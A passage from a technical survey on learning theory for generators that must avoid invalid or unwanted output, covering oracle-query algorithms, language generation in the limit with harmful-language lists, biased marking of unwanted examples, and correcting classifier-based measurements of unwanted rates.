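1. **Fit.** Find the model in $Q$ that has the lowest loss on the training examples and gives every forbidden item zero probability.
2. **Sample and query.** Generate $T$ outputs from this model and query the oracle about each.
3. **Stop or forbid.** If all the outputs are valid, return the model. Otherwise, add the invalid ones to the forbidden set and fit again.

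Hanneke and colleagues call the problem in the first step "generative modeling with negatives". If no model has passed after $R$ rounds, the learner picks one of the $R$ models at random and filters its outputs. The filter keeps an output only if at least one model from a later round could also have produced it. Otherwise, it substitutes an item known to be valid, such as a training example.

In the example with the hidden number, the first fit might return $q_7$. Its outputs include 7, which is invalid, so the next fit has to choose another model, perhaps $q_{12}$, and so on. The learner will probably never find $i^*$. Suppose it picks $q_7$ at the end. Later models can all produce 0, but none can produce 7, which is now forbidden. The filter therefore replaces every 7 with a training example, which is 0, so the final generator always outputs 0.

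The proof that this works in general has two parts.

**The output is almost always valid.** Write $q^i$ for the model from round $i$. Suppose the invalid items that another model in $Q$ can also produce make up at least $\varepsilon_2/R$ of the output of $q^i$. If $T$ is large enough, at least one of these items almost certainly appears in round $i$ and becomes forbidden, so the learner never picks that other model afterwards. The invalid items that each later model shares with $q^i$ therefore make up less than $\varepsilon_2/R$ of the output of $q^i$. There are fewer than $R$ later models, so the filter lets through less than $\varepsilon_2$ of invalid output in total.

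**The filter removes little of the data.** The learner never excludes $q^*$, because $q^*$ produces no invalid outputs. Every model it fits therefore has a training loss no higher than that of $q^*$. The filter can raise this loss by removing a data item $x$ that $q^i$ covers, but only if $q^i$ is the last model that can produce $x$. This happens in at most one round for each $x$. If the round is chosen at random from the $R$ rounds, the filter removes at most $1/R$ of the data in expectation, and each removed item adds at most $M$ to the loss. About $32M/\varepsilon_1$ rounds are enough to keep the increase within the tolerance with high probability.

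### What the guarantee costs

The algorithm succeeds with a probability of at least 3/4, using on the order of

$$\frac{M^2}{\varepsilon_1^2}\log|Q|\ \text{ training samples}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{M^2}{\varepsilon_1^2\,\varepsilon_2}\log|Q|\ \text{ queries}$$

where $|Q|$ is the number of models in the family. Repeating the whole procedure and testing each result brings the probability of success as close to 1 as the trainer likes. Apart from smaller logarithmic terms, the cost changes as follows:

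| Change | Training samples | Rounds | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve $\varepsilon_1$ (loss) | × 4 | × 2 | × 4 |
| Halve $\varepsilon_2$ (invalid output) | × 1 | × 1 | × 2 |
| Halve both | × 4 | × 2 | × 8 |
| Square the number of models | × 2 | × 1 | × 2 |

Tightening the limit on invalid output thus requires fewer additional queries than tightening the limit on the loss. With $M=10$, $\varepsilon_1=0.5$, $\varepsilon_2=0.01$ and a million candidate models, the constants in the proof give a worst case of 640 rounds of about 1.4 million queries each, or some 900 million queries in total. Only an automatic checker such as a compiler could answer that many. The learner may, however, find a valid model in the first round.

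The loss cap $M$ makes the problem worse for text. A 100-token passage in which each token has probability 0.3 has an uncapped loss of about 120. With $M=10$, every such passage would receive the maximum loss, and the learner couldn't distinguish a good language model from a bad one. Raising $M$ to 120 multiplies the number of queries by 144.

### The premises

The theorem counts each fit as a single unit of work, but exact fitting can be very hard. With boxes, and a loss of 1 for every data item outside the box, fitting means finding the box that contains the most training examples and no forbidden item, which is called the maximal box problem. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), which uses such boxes to define groups of patients, cites a proof that the problem is NP-hard in general, although it is tractable for any fixed number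 of dimensions. For neural networks, the penalties and discriminators described earlier only roughly approximate this step. They guarantee neither the lowest loss nor zero probability on the forbidden items.

A network with a million 16-bit weights has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so $\log|Q|$, the log of the family's size, is about 11 million. With the same tolerances as above, the bound rises to roughly 450 trillion queries. Hanneke and colleagues extend the theorem to infinite families by replacing $\log|Q|$ with measures of complexity. The measure for queries is the VC dimension of the sets of items that the models can produce, which is the largest number of points from which those sets can pick out every possible subset. The VC dimension is $2d$ for boxes but usually very large for neural networks.

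A more basic problem is that the family must contain at least one fully valid model. An ordinary language model gives every possible next token a nonzero probability, so it can produce any text, including invalid text. A family of such models therefore has no $q^*$, no model satisfies the constraint in the fitting step, and the final filter would let everything through. Applying the theorem would require setting small probabilities to exactly zero.

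Hanneke and colleagues suggest cleaning a contaminated training set by querying the oracle about each example and removing the invalid ones, which takes far fewer queries than the main loop. The cleaned data does not match the subtraction target, because the oracle has to give the same verdict on an item every time. If it accepts the wound picture C from the earlier example, all the gore site's wound pictures stay in the data, and C makes up 20% of it instead of 10%. If it rejects C, the result is deletion.

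### Why the learner has to query its own outputs

A fixed set of unwanted examples can support the fitting step but not the rest of the algorithm. In the hidden-number example, a list of a million invalid numbers out of a trillion excludes only one model in a million. The learner then picks one of the remaining models, which is almost certainly invalid too, and the list provides no way to detect this.

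Checking a model's own outputs quickly reveals whether it produces invalid ones. If 1% of its outputs are invalid, 300 samples have a 95% chance of containing at least one invalid item, however many possible items there are. The learner only needs to find the parts of the invalid region that its current model reaches. The model may make different mistakes after each new fit, so earlier checks cannot show that the new model is valid.

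This may be why Regenwetter and colleagues got better results with invalid shapes from a generator than with damaged copies of good ones. But their set of generated shapes was fixed, so their method amounts to a single round of the loop.

Work on classification shows more precisely what queries add. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that see only valid examples and must find a rule that never accepts an invalid item. Suppose the valid points in a plane are those on one side of an unknown straight line. Valid examples alone are not enough to learn such a rule. But a learner that can make queries can draw a triangle around its examples and ask whether the three corners are valid. If they are, so is everything inside. The learner may have to try several triangles, and it can't prepare its queries in advance because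 the useful triangles depend on the examples it has seen.

Queries do not help with every validity rule. If every item is valid except perhaps one unknown item, a learner that must never accept an invalid item would have to find that exception. Valid generative modeling avoids this problem by allowing a share $\varepsilon_2$ of the generator's output to be invalid. A single invalid item then matters only if the generator produces it often, and in that case sampling will find it.

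The oracle also has to be right about the outputs the loop produces, which may differ from the data used to train an automatic checker. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) gives a guarantee for a learned checker of mathematical reasoning. It covers the reasoning steps the generator produces in response to the checker's decisions, even though these steps follow a different distribution from a fixed training set.

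### When fewer queries are enough

*Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) showed that the learner needs no queries if $Q$ contains the true data distribution and the data is fully valid. It can choose the model that makes the training examples most probable.

If a model's outputs are invalid with probability above $\varepsilon_2$, it assigns probability less than $1-\varepsilon_2$ to valid items. On $n$ valid examples, the expected ratio of its likelihood to that of the true distribution is therefore below $(1-\varepsilon_2)^n$, and so is the chance that it fits the examples at least as well as the true distribution. With a million candidate models and $\varepsilon_2=0.01$, about 1,700 examples are enough to exclude all such models with 95% confidence. Rittler and Chaudhuri also proved that any proper learner needs a number of examples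 that grows at least in proportion to $1/\varepsilon_2$.

The assumptions behind this result rule out the original difficulty, since the L-shaped data caused trouble only because no rectangle could match it. The result also doesn't help with contamination, because the best-fitting model would reproduce it.

Their other result allows the model family to be wrong but assumes that the rule for validity is simple, with VC dimension $D$. The learner fits a generator without any constraint, queries the oracle about a sample of the generator's outputs, trains a classifier on the answers and the training data, and rejects any output the classifier labels invalid. This takes about $D/\varepsilon_2$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a stricter limit on the loss no longer increases the number of queries.

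This procedure requires a reasonable share of the generator's output to be valid already. If only 10% is valid, rejecting the rest makes any invalid output that the classifier misses ten times as common among what remains. For a user with a good checker and a decent generator, the procedure is much more practical than the original algorithm, and it needs only one fit.

*PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) shows how to run a similar loop without an oracle. It assumes that the items are strings of $n$ bits, all valid strings are equally likely, and the validity rule belongs to a known class. The learner first finds any rule that accepts all the training examples. If this rule accepts a million strings and only a thousand strings are valid, a random string that it accepts has at least a 99.9% chance of being invalid. The learner can therefore treat a few such strings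 as invalid without checking them.

The learner then finds another rule that accepts the training examples but rejects these strings, and keeps only the strings that both rules accept. Each round at least halves the set with high probability, so about $n$ rounds are enough. The loop has to stop once the set is not much larger than the valid one, because its samples may then be valid, and the learner needs another method from there. The loop is computationally difficult because the learner has to sample from strings that satisfy up to $n$ rules at once. Kalavasis and colleagues prove, under a cryptographic assumption, that being able to sample strings that satisfy a single rule is not enough in general.

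### Checking partial outputs

A checker can also run while the generator is producing an item. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a checker that determines whether the beginning of a text has any acceptable ending. Suppose a generator produces 20 random bits, one per call, and the only acceptable string is all zeros. Generating whole strings and rejecting the bad ones takes about 21 million calls on average, while checking after every bit and redrawing the bad ones takes an average of 40.

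But this procedure distorts the distribution. Suppose the generator produces three random bits and every string except 111 is acceptable. The seven acceptable strings should be equally likely. But bit-by-bit checking changes only strings that begin with 11, by forcing the last bit to be 0, so 110 appears a quarter of the time and each of the others an eighth. To avoid this, the checker would have to estimate how likely an acceptable ending is, as DIRECTOR's classifier does, instead of only checking whether one exists.

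### Allowing some invalid output

The requirement that $q^*$ never produce anything invalid makes the original algorithm fragile. If the oracle wrongly rejects even one item that an otherwise excellent model can produce, that model no longer counts as valid, and the learner may have to choose a much worse one.

Hanneke and colleagues therefore also consider a relaxed version, which compares the learner with the best model whose unwanted rate is at most $\alpha$ and allows the learner a rate of up to $\alpha+\varepsilon_2$. This version could accommodate language models that give every text a nonzero probability. The oracle may also return fractions, so the wound picture could count as 5/9 invalid.

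A single invalid output no longer disqualifies a model, so a forbidden set doesn't work. The learner samples from an equal mixture of all the models whose loss is below some limit, but replaces an output with a known valid item if the model that produced it gives it far more probability than the models do on average. This limits how much any one model can affect the estimates, and it reduces coverage only slightly because only a few models can be far above the average for any given item.

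If the mixture's unwanted rate is low enough, the learner returns the mixture. Otherwise, it uses the same samples to estimate each model's unwanted rate and discards the models whose rates are too high. Each pass discards at least a fraction $\varepsilon_2/5$ of the remaining models, so the process ends after about $\log|Q|/\varepsilon_2$ passes. If no models are left, the learner raises the limit on the loss and starts again.

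The number of training samples is of the same order as before, but the number of queries rises to about

$$\frac{M^3}{\varepsilon_1^3\,\varepsilon_2^3}\log^2|Q|$$

times a logarithmic factor. Halving either tolerance now takes about eight times as many queries, and halving both takes 64 times as many. The larger obstacle is that the learner has to keep a list of all the models and evaluate each one. This is possible for a million models but not for all the settings of a neural network.

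Hanneke and colleagues asked whether the relaxed version has an efficient algorithm when a fitting routine does the optimization, as in the original version. Six years later, Rittler and Chaudhuri knew of no other theoretical work on this formulation, and their own results compare the learner only with fully valid models. The question still appears to be open. Related results exist for learning in the limit, where a generator sees an endless stream of valid examples and has no time limit. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that tolerating some invalid output makes more collections of languages learnable in that setting. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) shows that even a learner that can make queries cannot always certify that its output is valid.

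## Wanted and harmful languages: what can be learned from examples alone

In negative-unlabeled learning, the learner has only two sets of examples and cannot check whether an output is valid, as it could in the previous section. The theory of learning in the limit studies what a learner can do with examples alone, given unlimited data and time, when an adversary chooses the order of the examples.

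Gold introduced the setting in 1967. A language is any set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences. An adversary picks a language $K$ from a collection that the learner knows. The collection may be infinite but must be countable, meaning its members can be numbered $L_1, L_2, L_3$ and so on. The adversary then lists the strings of $K$ one by one, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner gives an answer and gets no feedback. It succeeds if it makes no mistakes after some point.

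### Identifying a language and generating from it

Gold's learner has to identify $K$, which Gold proved is impossible in general. In 1980, Angluin worked out exactly which collections of languages make it possible. In a simple example where it is impossible, the strings are integers, and the candidate languages are "all integers" and, for each $n$, "all integers from $-n$ up". The adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 up". If the learner never does, the adversary keeps going, and the learner fails because that language is the true one. If the learner does, the adversary shows $-1$ and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from $-1$ up", then shows $-2$, and so on. If this goes on forever, the adversary lists every integer, so the true language is "all integers" and the learner has been wrong infinitely often.

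*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) sets an easier task, in which the learner only has to produce a new string from $K$. This is trivial in the example, where a learner that has seen 5 can output 6 because every candidate that contains 5 also contains every number above it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every countable collection.

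Their learner drops any candidate that lacks a string it has seen. A surviving candidate is critical if it lies inside every earlier survivor, and after $t$ strings the learner generates from the last critical candidate among the first $t$. Suppose $K$ is the 40th candidate. Each of the 39 candidates before it either contains all of $K$ or lacks some string of $K$, in which case the learner drops it when that string appears. Once all of those are gone, $K$ lies inside every earlier survivor and stays critical. Any later critical candidate lies inside $K$, so generating from it is also safe, even though the learner never identifies which candidate is $K$.

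### Breadth and outside strings

This method can end up generating from smaller and smaller parts of $K$. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) asks whether a generator can avoid this and still be valid. It defines breadth as the ability to produce every string of $K$ that the learner has not yet seen. Unlike coverage, breadth is all or nothing, so a generator that misses one unseen string lacks it.

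In the integer example, suppose the learner has seen every integer from $-5$ to 100. Then 101 is certainly valid. But if $K$ starts at $-5$, producing $-6$ is an error, and if $K$ is all the integers, never producing $-6$ leaves a gap.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that this conflict arises in every collection that does not allow identification. Suppose a generator achieved both validity and breadth. Eventually its possible outputs, together with the strings already seen, would be exactly $K$. One could then compare each candidate with this set, string by string, and guess the first candidate that had agreed so far. This would identify $K$, which is impossible. The proof requires a way to decide whether the generator can produce a given string, which exists for any model that writes one token at a time. Later work extended the impossibility to all kinds of generators under a slightly different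 condition on the collection.

A learner can always achieve partial breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* cites a proof by Kleinberg and Wei that, for any countable collection, a learner can over time output at least half of $K$, measured along a fixed ordering of the strings. No learner can guarantee more than half, because the adversary may list the other strings first.

Full breadth becomes possible if the learner also sees strings from outside $K$. In this setting, every string in the domain eventually appears, labeled as inside or outside $K$. The learner guesses the first candidate consistent with all the labels so far. Every wrong candidate differs from $K$ on at least one string, and that string's label eventually rules it out, so the learner settles on $K$ and can generate all of it. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that this works for every countable collection, and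 that with randomly drawn examples the probability of a wrong guess falls exponentially. They see the result as theoretical support for training language models on human feedback.

### Safe generation

In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) concluded that a set of unwanted examples does not solve the problem. In their setting, the adversary picks two languages, $K$ and a harmful language $H$, from two known countable collections, and gives the learner a list of each. The languages may overlap. The learner must produce new strings from $K\setminus H$, the strings in $K$ but not in $H$. If $K\setminus H$ is finite, the learner must eventually answer with a special symbol, $\bot$, every time.

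This setting is close to negative-unlabeled learning. The list of $K$ corresponds to the unlabeled collection, because any string on it may be unwanted. The list of $H$ corresponds to the marked examples but is more complete, since every unwanted string eventually appears on it. The target is deletion, because a string in both languages counts as unwanted, as the wound picture would.

An example with integers shows why the task can be impossible. The adversary chooses from these cases, with one case for each $n=0,1,2,\dots$:

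| | $K$ | $H$ | Wanted: $K\setminus H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case $n$ | all integers up to $n$ | negative even numbers and $-1,\dots,-n$ | $0,\dots,n$ and the odd numbers below $-n$ |
| Limit case | all integers | all negative integers | $0,1,2,\dots$ |

The adversary starts as if case 2 were true. Once it has listed 0, 1 and 2, the only new wanted numbers are $-3, -5, -7, \ldots$ If the learner never outputs one of these, the adversary stays with case 2 and the learner fails. If the learner outputs, say, $-101$, the adversary adds $-101$ to the list of $H$ and continues as if case 101 were true, which fits everything shown so far. To be right in case 101, the learner has to output an odd number below $-101$, and when it does, the adversary moves on again. If this never ends, the adversary has listed all the integers for $K$ and all the negative ones for $H$. The limit case is then true,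 and all those odd negative numbers were unwanted.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues use a similar adversary, but in their construction there appear to be infinitely many wanted strings at each stage, while in the limit there are none and the right answer is $\bot$. The integer example shows that the difficulty remains even when there is always something left to generate, because every case in the table has infinitely many wanted numbers.

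### Is safe generation as hard as identification?

Anastasopoulos and colleagues' main theorem states that safe generation is at least as hard as identification. Suppose a program could solve every safe generation problem. A learner trying to identify a language could give it two candidates at a time, $L_i$ as $K$ and $L_j$ as $H$. If $L_i$ lies inside $L_j$, nothing is left to generate and the program has to answer $\bot$, so the learner can tell which candidates lie inside which. The learner could then sort the surviving candidates so that each comes before any larger one that contains it, and guess the first. This is meant to solve the central problem of identification, that examples from $K$ can never rule out a larger language that contains $K$.

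The proof has a gap because it relies on the learner eventually dropping every wrong candidate that comes before $K$ in the sorted list, but infinitely many such candidates may turn up over time. In the first integer example, the learner already knows that every "from $-n$ up" lies inside "all integers", but this does not help because whenever it drops one of the smaller candidates, another still fits. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that identification remains impossible whatever the learner's computing power, so information about which language contains which cannot be enough. The adversary argument establishes the impossibility of safe generation directly, without this proof.

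Anastasopoulos and colleagues also point out that no program can always decide whether $K\setminus H$ is empty, even given exact descriptions of both languages. They conclude that safe generation can fail even when both languages are identifiable. The conclusion holds for learners that are computer programs, but the undecidability of emptiness is not quite the right reason, because a learner could answer $\bot$ until a search found a string in $K\setminus H$. The learner cannot determine, even in the limit, whether $K\setminus H$ is infinite. Safe generation is possible if both collections are identifiable and an oracle reports whether one set minus another is empty.

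### When safe generation is possible

The task is also possible when the overlap between $K$ and $H$ is finite. The learner can use Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method on the list of $K$ and avoid repeating any string from either list. Every string in the overlap eventually appears, and from then on all the remaining strings of $K$ are wanted. If the languages don't overlap, the learner can ignore the list of $H$, although it may still help the learner achieve breadth.

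Another favorable case is a pair of collections in which every candidate for $K$ contains infinitely many strings outside every candidate for $H$. Anastasopoulos and colleagues' learner combines a small candidate for $K$ with a large one for $H$ and generates from the difference. For $H$, the learner can take the first candidate on the list that contains every harmful string seen so far. Candidates that lack part of $H$ eventually drop out, so the learner settles on one that contains all of $H$ and perhaps more. The same rule would fail for $K$, because a candidate that is too large for $K$ leads to errors, whereas one that is too large for $H$ only removes some wanted strings. The collections in the earlier table do not meet the condition, because "all integers up to $n$" minus "all negative integers" leaves only the numbers from 0 to $n$, and the adversary can list those.

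The task is also possible when the learner knows a rule for what is harmful, as long as enough wanted strings exist. Anastasopoulos and colleagues give the example of a rule that counts every string containing the word "bomb" as harmful. The learner can remove these strings from the list of $K$ and treat the rest as a clean list of wanted strings. Anastasopoulos and colleagues infer that narrow definitions of harm are easier to satisfy, and that an overly broad definition can make the task impossible by covering most or all of $K$.

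### Why the two results agree

Kalavasis and colleagues found that strings from outside the language make everything possible, while Anastasopoulos and colleagues found that a list of harmful strings does not. The results are compatible because the learners receive different information about each string:

| String | With full labels for $K\setminus H$ | With lists of $K$ and $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| In $K$ only | "wanted" | appears on the list of $K$ |
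| In both | "unwanted" | appears on both lists, possibly much later on one |
| In $H$ only | "unwanted" | appears on the list of $H$ |
| In neither | "unwanted" | never appears |

With full labels, the learner in the integer example would eventually find out whether $-103$ is wanted, and the adversary could not change the answer afterwards. With two lists, a number that has appeared only on the list of $K$ might still appear on the list of $H$ later, so the learner never receives confirmation that a string is wanted. The lists also never show strings that are in neither language, although these would help to rule out wrong candidates.

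If the languages did not overlap, a string's presence on the list of $K$ would be enough to show that it is wanted. When they overlap, the learner has to rely on the string's absence from the list of $H$, but at any finite time the adversary may not have listed it there yet.

A deadline for listing harmful strings would solve the problem. Suppose every string in the overlap had to appear on the list of $H$ within 1,000 steps of its first appearance on the list of $K$. The learner could then wait 1,000 steps after each string first appears on the list of $K$ and treat it as wanted if it is still missing from the list of $H$. This would give the learner a complete list of $K\setminus H$ with no harmful strings, from which it could generate by Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method.

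### Queries and tolerated errors

Queries can replace the missing labels, but only if the learner can keep making them. A learner that can ask about one string at every step can go through the whole domain in order and obtain full labels. A finite number of queries does not help in the integer example. Whenever the learner asks about a negative number, the adversary says that it is in $H$ and moves to a case where that is true. When the learner has used all its queries, the adversary continues as before. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback*, proved that finitely many queries also do not make any additional collection learnable in ordinary generation from a single list.

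*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* lets the learner make mistakes forever, as long as they make up no more than a given share of its steps. With a single list, this helps only for uncountable collections, because for countable ones the learner can already stop making mistakes. With two lists, it can help for countable collections too, though not by much in the integer example. A learner that alternates between new positive numbers and ever lower odd negative ones is wrong about half the time, whichever case in the table is true. No learner can guarantee a lower rate. To do better in case $n$, a learner would have to spend most of its steps on odd negative numbers, and the adversary can wait for this before moving on. All those outputs are errors in the limit case.

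*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* notes that a learner can also keep its error rate low by repeating a few correct strings, even if most of the distinct strings it produces are wrong.

### From endless lists to finite data

The point in "from some point on" may come very late, and the learner cannot tell when it has reached it. For a finite collection and a single list, Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed that a number of examples fixed in advance is enough. The learner outputs strings shared by all the candidates that are still consistent with the examples, so it runs out of new strings only if those candidates share finitely many strings and it has already seen them all. The number of examples it needs therefore depends on the largest finite overlap between candidates.

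In *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) calculated how large this number can be. Their formulas give the following upper bounds for three candidate languages over a two-letter alphabet, each defined by a five-state machine that reads one letter at a time.

| Type of machine | Examples, no queries | Examples, one query |
|---|---|---|
| Any | $2^{125}\approx4\times10^{37}$ | $2^{25}\approx34$ million |
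| Never returns to a state it has left | $2^{13}=8{,}192$ | $2^9=512$ |

One query helps so much because it can always eliminate at least one candidate. For context-free languages, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets, a sufficient number exists but no algorithm can compute it. Butoi and Cotterell also allow up to $k$ wrong strings on the list, which adds at most $k$ examples per candidate. But $k$ is fixed, while the number of unwanted items in a contaminated collection grows with the size of the collection.

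Safe generation has no such bound, even for finite collections. Suppose that $K$ is either the even numbers or all positive integers, and $H$ is either the multiples of 4 or the even numbers. The adversary shows a million even numbers on the list of $K$ and a million multiples of 4 on the list of $H$. The wanted numbers are 2, 6, 10 and so on if both languages are the smaller candidates, but the odd numbers if both are the larger ones. No output is right in both cases, and more examples of the same kind would not help. The learner still succeeds in the limit by assuming that each language is its smaller candidate until a number outside that candidate appears on the language's list. If both languages turn out to be the even numbers, nothing is left to generate and the learner answers $\bot$.

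These results do not show that a real generator must have a high unwanted rate. The impossibility proofs show that every learner fails on some pair of languages and some order of examples, and the order may depend on the learner's own outputs. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that random examples do not remove the conflict between validity and breadth. But they count a generator as invalid if it has any chance of producing a string outside $K$, so a model that produces one unwanted image in a billion fails just as one that produces only unwanted images does. They leave open how much of the language a generator must miss if it is allowed a given error rate.

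The practical methods in earlier sections also assume that the marked examples are a random draw from the unwanted data, but the adversary is free to violate this assumption. When it holds, the absence of a mark is informative. If moderators have a one-in-ten chance of marking each appearance of an unwanted picture, the probability that 100 appearances all go unmarked is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. A trainer who sees a picture 100 times without a mark can therefore be fairly confident that it is wanted. This does not work for kinds of picture that the moderators never mark.

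## Coverage and measurement: what a low rate of unwanted output shows

A generator with a very low measured rate of unwanted output may still produce kinds of unwanted data that nobody marked or that the classifier doesn't recognize. Takahashi and colleagues describe the first problem as a limitation of their method. In their example, all odd digits are unwanted but only 1s, 3s, 5s and 7s are marked, so they expect the trained model to keep drawing 9s.

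The subtraction formula leads to the same conclusion. It leaves the 9s in place when only the other odd digits are marked, just as it left the gore site's wound pictures in place when someone marked only torture scenes. Suppose the unlabeled collection holds 25,000 even digits and 500 of each odd digit. Perfectly subtracting the other odd digits leaves 25,500 images, 2.0% of them 9s, slightly more than the 1.8% in the original collection. Correcting the contamination rate $\beta$ to its true value of 9.1% doesn't help. The largest rate that fits this marked set is 2,000 in 27,500, or 7.3%, so a trainer who uses the true rate subtracts too many 1s, 3s, 5s and 7s and still no 9s.

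This happens because the method assumes that the marked examples are a random draw from the unwanted data. A neural network might still avoid some 9s because they look like 7s, but 9s also look like 4s, which are wanted.

### Uneven marking and missing kinds

If people mark every kind of unwanted item at least occasionally, the trainer can correct for uneven marking. *PUe* (2026) trains a classifier that weights each marked example by the inverse of its estimated chance of being marked. The difficulty is estimating that chance. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, use a confidence score for each marked example, meaning the probability that an item like it is unwanted. Such a score could come from averaging several annotators' labels. The weight is then

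$$\frac{P(\text{unwanted}\mid x)}{P(\text{marked}\mid x)}$$

The confidence score supplies the numerator, and an ordinary classifier trained to separate marked from unmarked items supplies the denominator. The moderator in the earlier example marks 10% of the gore site's torture scenes but only 2% of its wound pictures. Five in nine wound pictures come from the gore site, so the weight for a marked one is $0.556/0.0111=50$. The weight for a marked torture scene is $1/0.1=10$. These are the same weights as before, but the trainer didn't need to know the moderator's marking rates.

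Kumagai and colleagues prove that the method still learns to rank items correctly from least to most likely to be unwanted when the scores are not accurate probabilities, as long as the scores put items in the right order. A correct ranking is enough for a detector, but a generator that aims to subtract the unwanted data needs the probabilities themselves. The method also requires every kind of unwanted item to have some chance of being marked, because if no 9s are marked, for example, there are none to give a larger weight.

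In *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) calculate how uneven marking affects the number of marked examples a classifier needs. Let $r$ be the smallest ratio between a group's share of the marked examples and its share of all unwanted data. If 9s are 20% of the unwanted data but 2% of the marked examples, $r$ is 0.1. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number needed grows as $1/r$, so this trainer needs about ten times as many marked examples as with random marking. If nobody marks a 9, $r$ is zero and no number of marked examples is enough.

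Outside knowledge about which groups should be treated alike could replace the missing examples. In the upper bound, the only groups that count are those on which two candidate rules disagree. If every rule the learner considers treats 9s like 7s, marked 7s are enough. However, the theorem is about classifiers, and it assumes that one of the candidate rules is perfect.

Takahashi and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to mark a greater variety of examples. They expect a few photographs to be enough for one person's face, and more to be needed for a broad category such as vehicles. Their experiments on faces and on small photographs of animals and vehicles each used 200 marked images, and they take this as a sign that the method generalizes to some extent. But avoiding new faces of a marked kind is easier than avoiding a kind that was never marked. A more direct test would leave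 trucks out of the marked vehicles and count the trucks the model generates.

Even random marking misses rare kinds. If a kind makes up 1% of the unwanted data, 200 random marks will miss it 13% of the time, and 300 will miss it 5% of the time. If there are 100 such kinds, 300 marks will miss about five of them on average. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) deals with cases where many outcomes are possible and a bound has to hold for all those that have not appeared.

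Their other suggestion is to add information such as text descriptions. The phrase "odd digits" covers 9 even without an example image of a 9. Takagi and Sugiyama's sampler can use a conditional model of the unwanted data in place of reference images, and a text-to-image model given a prompt can serve as that conditional model. How well this works depends on how well the model connects the words to the images. A model that associates "odd digit" mainly with 1s and 3s would leave the same gap.

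The simplest way to find a missing kind of unwanted data is to look at the unlabeled data. A random sample of 500 images from the digit collection would contain about nine 9s, and anyone who knows that odd digits are unwanted would notice them.

Incomplete examples of unwanted data seem to matter less than the absence of whole kinds of it. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) hid parts of the text that a language model was supposed to forget. Unlearning worked almost as well with up to about 30% of the text hidden, but deteriorated beyond that. Every passage was still partly visible, so this result gives little evidence about kinds of text that are missing altogether.

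### Correcting for the classifier's errors

The classifier that measures the unwanted rate can have the same gap in coverage as the generator. If the evaluator trains the classifier on marked 1s, 3s, 5s and 7s, it may count every generated 9 as wanted. Takahashi and colleagues avoided this problem by using fully labeled data, but their classifiers still made ordinary classification errors.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct for such mistakes with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let $q_w$ be the share of wanted images that the classifier labels correctly, $q_u$ the same share for unwanted images, and $\hat p$ the share of all outputs that it labels wanted. The corrected share of wanted outputs is

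$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p+q_u-1}{q_w+q_u-1}$$

The MNIST classifier had an accuracy of 98.46%. If it makes both kinds of mistake equally often, a flawless generator would score 0.985, and correcting for the mistakes raises the PU diffusion model's score for even digits from 0.978 to 0.993. The table applies the same correction to other models trained from scratch. In each case, 0.909 of the unlabeled training images were wanted.

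| Wanted class | Model | Reported share wanted | Corrected, equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even | Ordinary | 0.904 | 0.917 |
| MNIST, even | PU diffusion | 0.978 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10, animals | Ordinary | 0.917 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10, animals | PU diffusion | 0.967 | 1.010 |
| CIFAR-10, vehicles | Ordinary | 0.762 | 0.786 |
| CIFAR-10, vehicles | PU diffusion | 0.842 | 0.873 |

On MNIST, the correction makes the method look better. The unwanted rate falls from 8.3% to 0.7%, a factor of 12, whereas the reported rates differ by a factor of about four. On CIFAR-10 animals, however, the corrected share is above 1, which is impossible, so the error rates cannot be equal. (Lee and colleagues cut their confidence intervals off at 0 and 1, which is sensible for reporting but can hide this kind of warning.)

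The ordinary models give a rough estimate of the classifier's real error rates. If they generate animals and vehicles exactly in the training proportions, their two reported rates imply that the classifier recognizes 99.2% of generated animals but only 83.7% of generated vehicles. Correcting for these rates gives the PU models wanted shares of 0.969 for animals and 1.006 for vehicles. The excess over 1 is about what chance would explain. On this reading, nearly all the "animals" from the PU vehicle model were badly drawn vehicles, and the method worked much better than its reported 15.8% unwanted rate suggests.

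This depends on the classifier making the same mistakes on both models' images. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this as the condition for reusing one set of error rates across models. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator $q_w+q_u-1$ is small, as it is for a weak classifier. It is also unclear what the published accuracies measure, because Takahashi and colleagues say only that they trained the classifiers on "a classification task". If the task was to tell ten digits apart, confusing a 3 with a 5 would lower the accuracy but not change the unwanted rate.

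Estimating the classifier's error rates takes a lot of labeling when unwanted output is rare. If a check of 500 wanted images finds that the classifier labels 98.5% of them correctly, the uncertainty in that figure alone gives the corrected rate of 0.7% a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. It would be easier to look at the flagged images, since a reported rate of 2.2% amounts to about 108 images in a batch of 4,926 digits.

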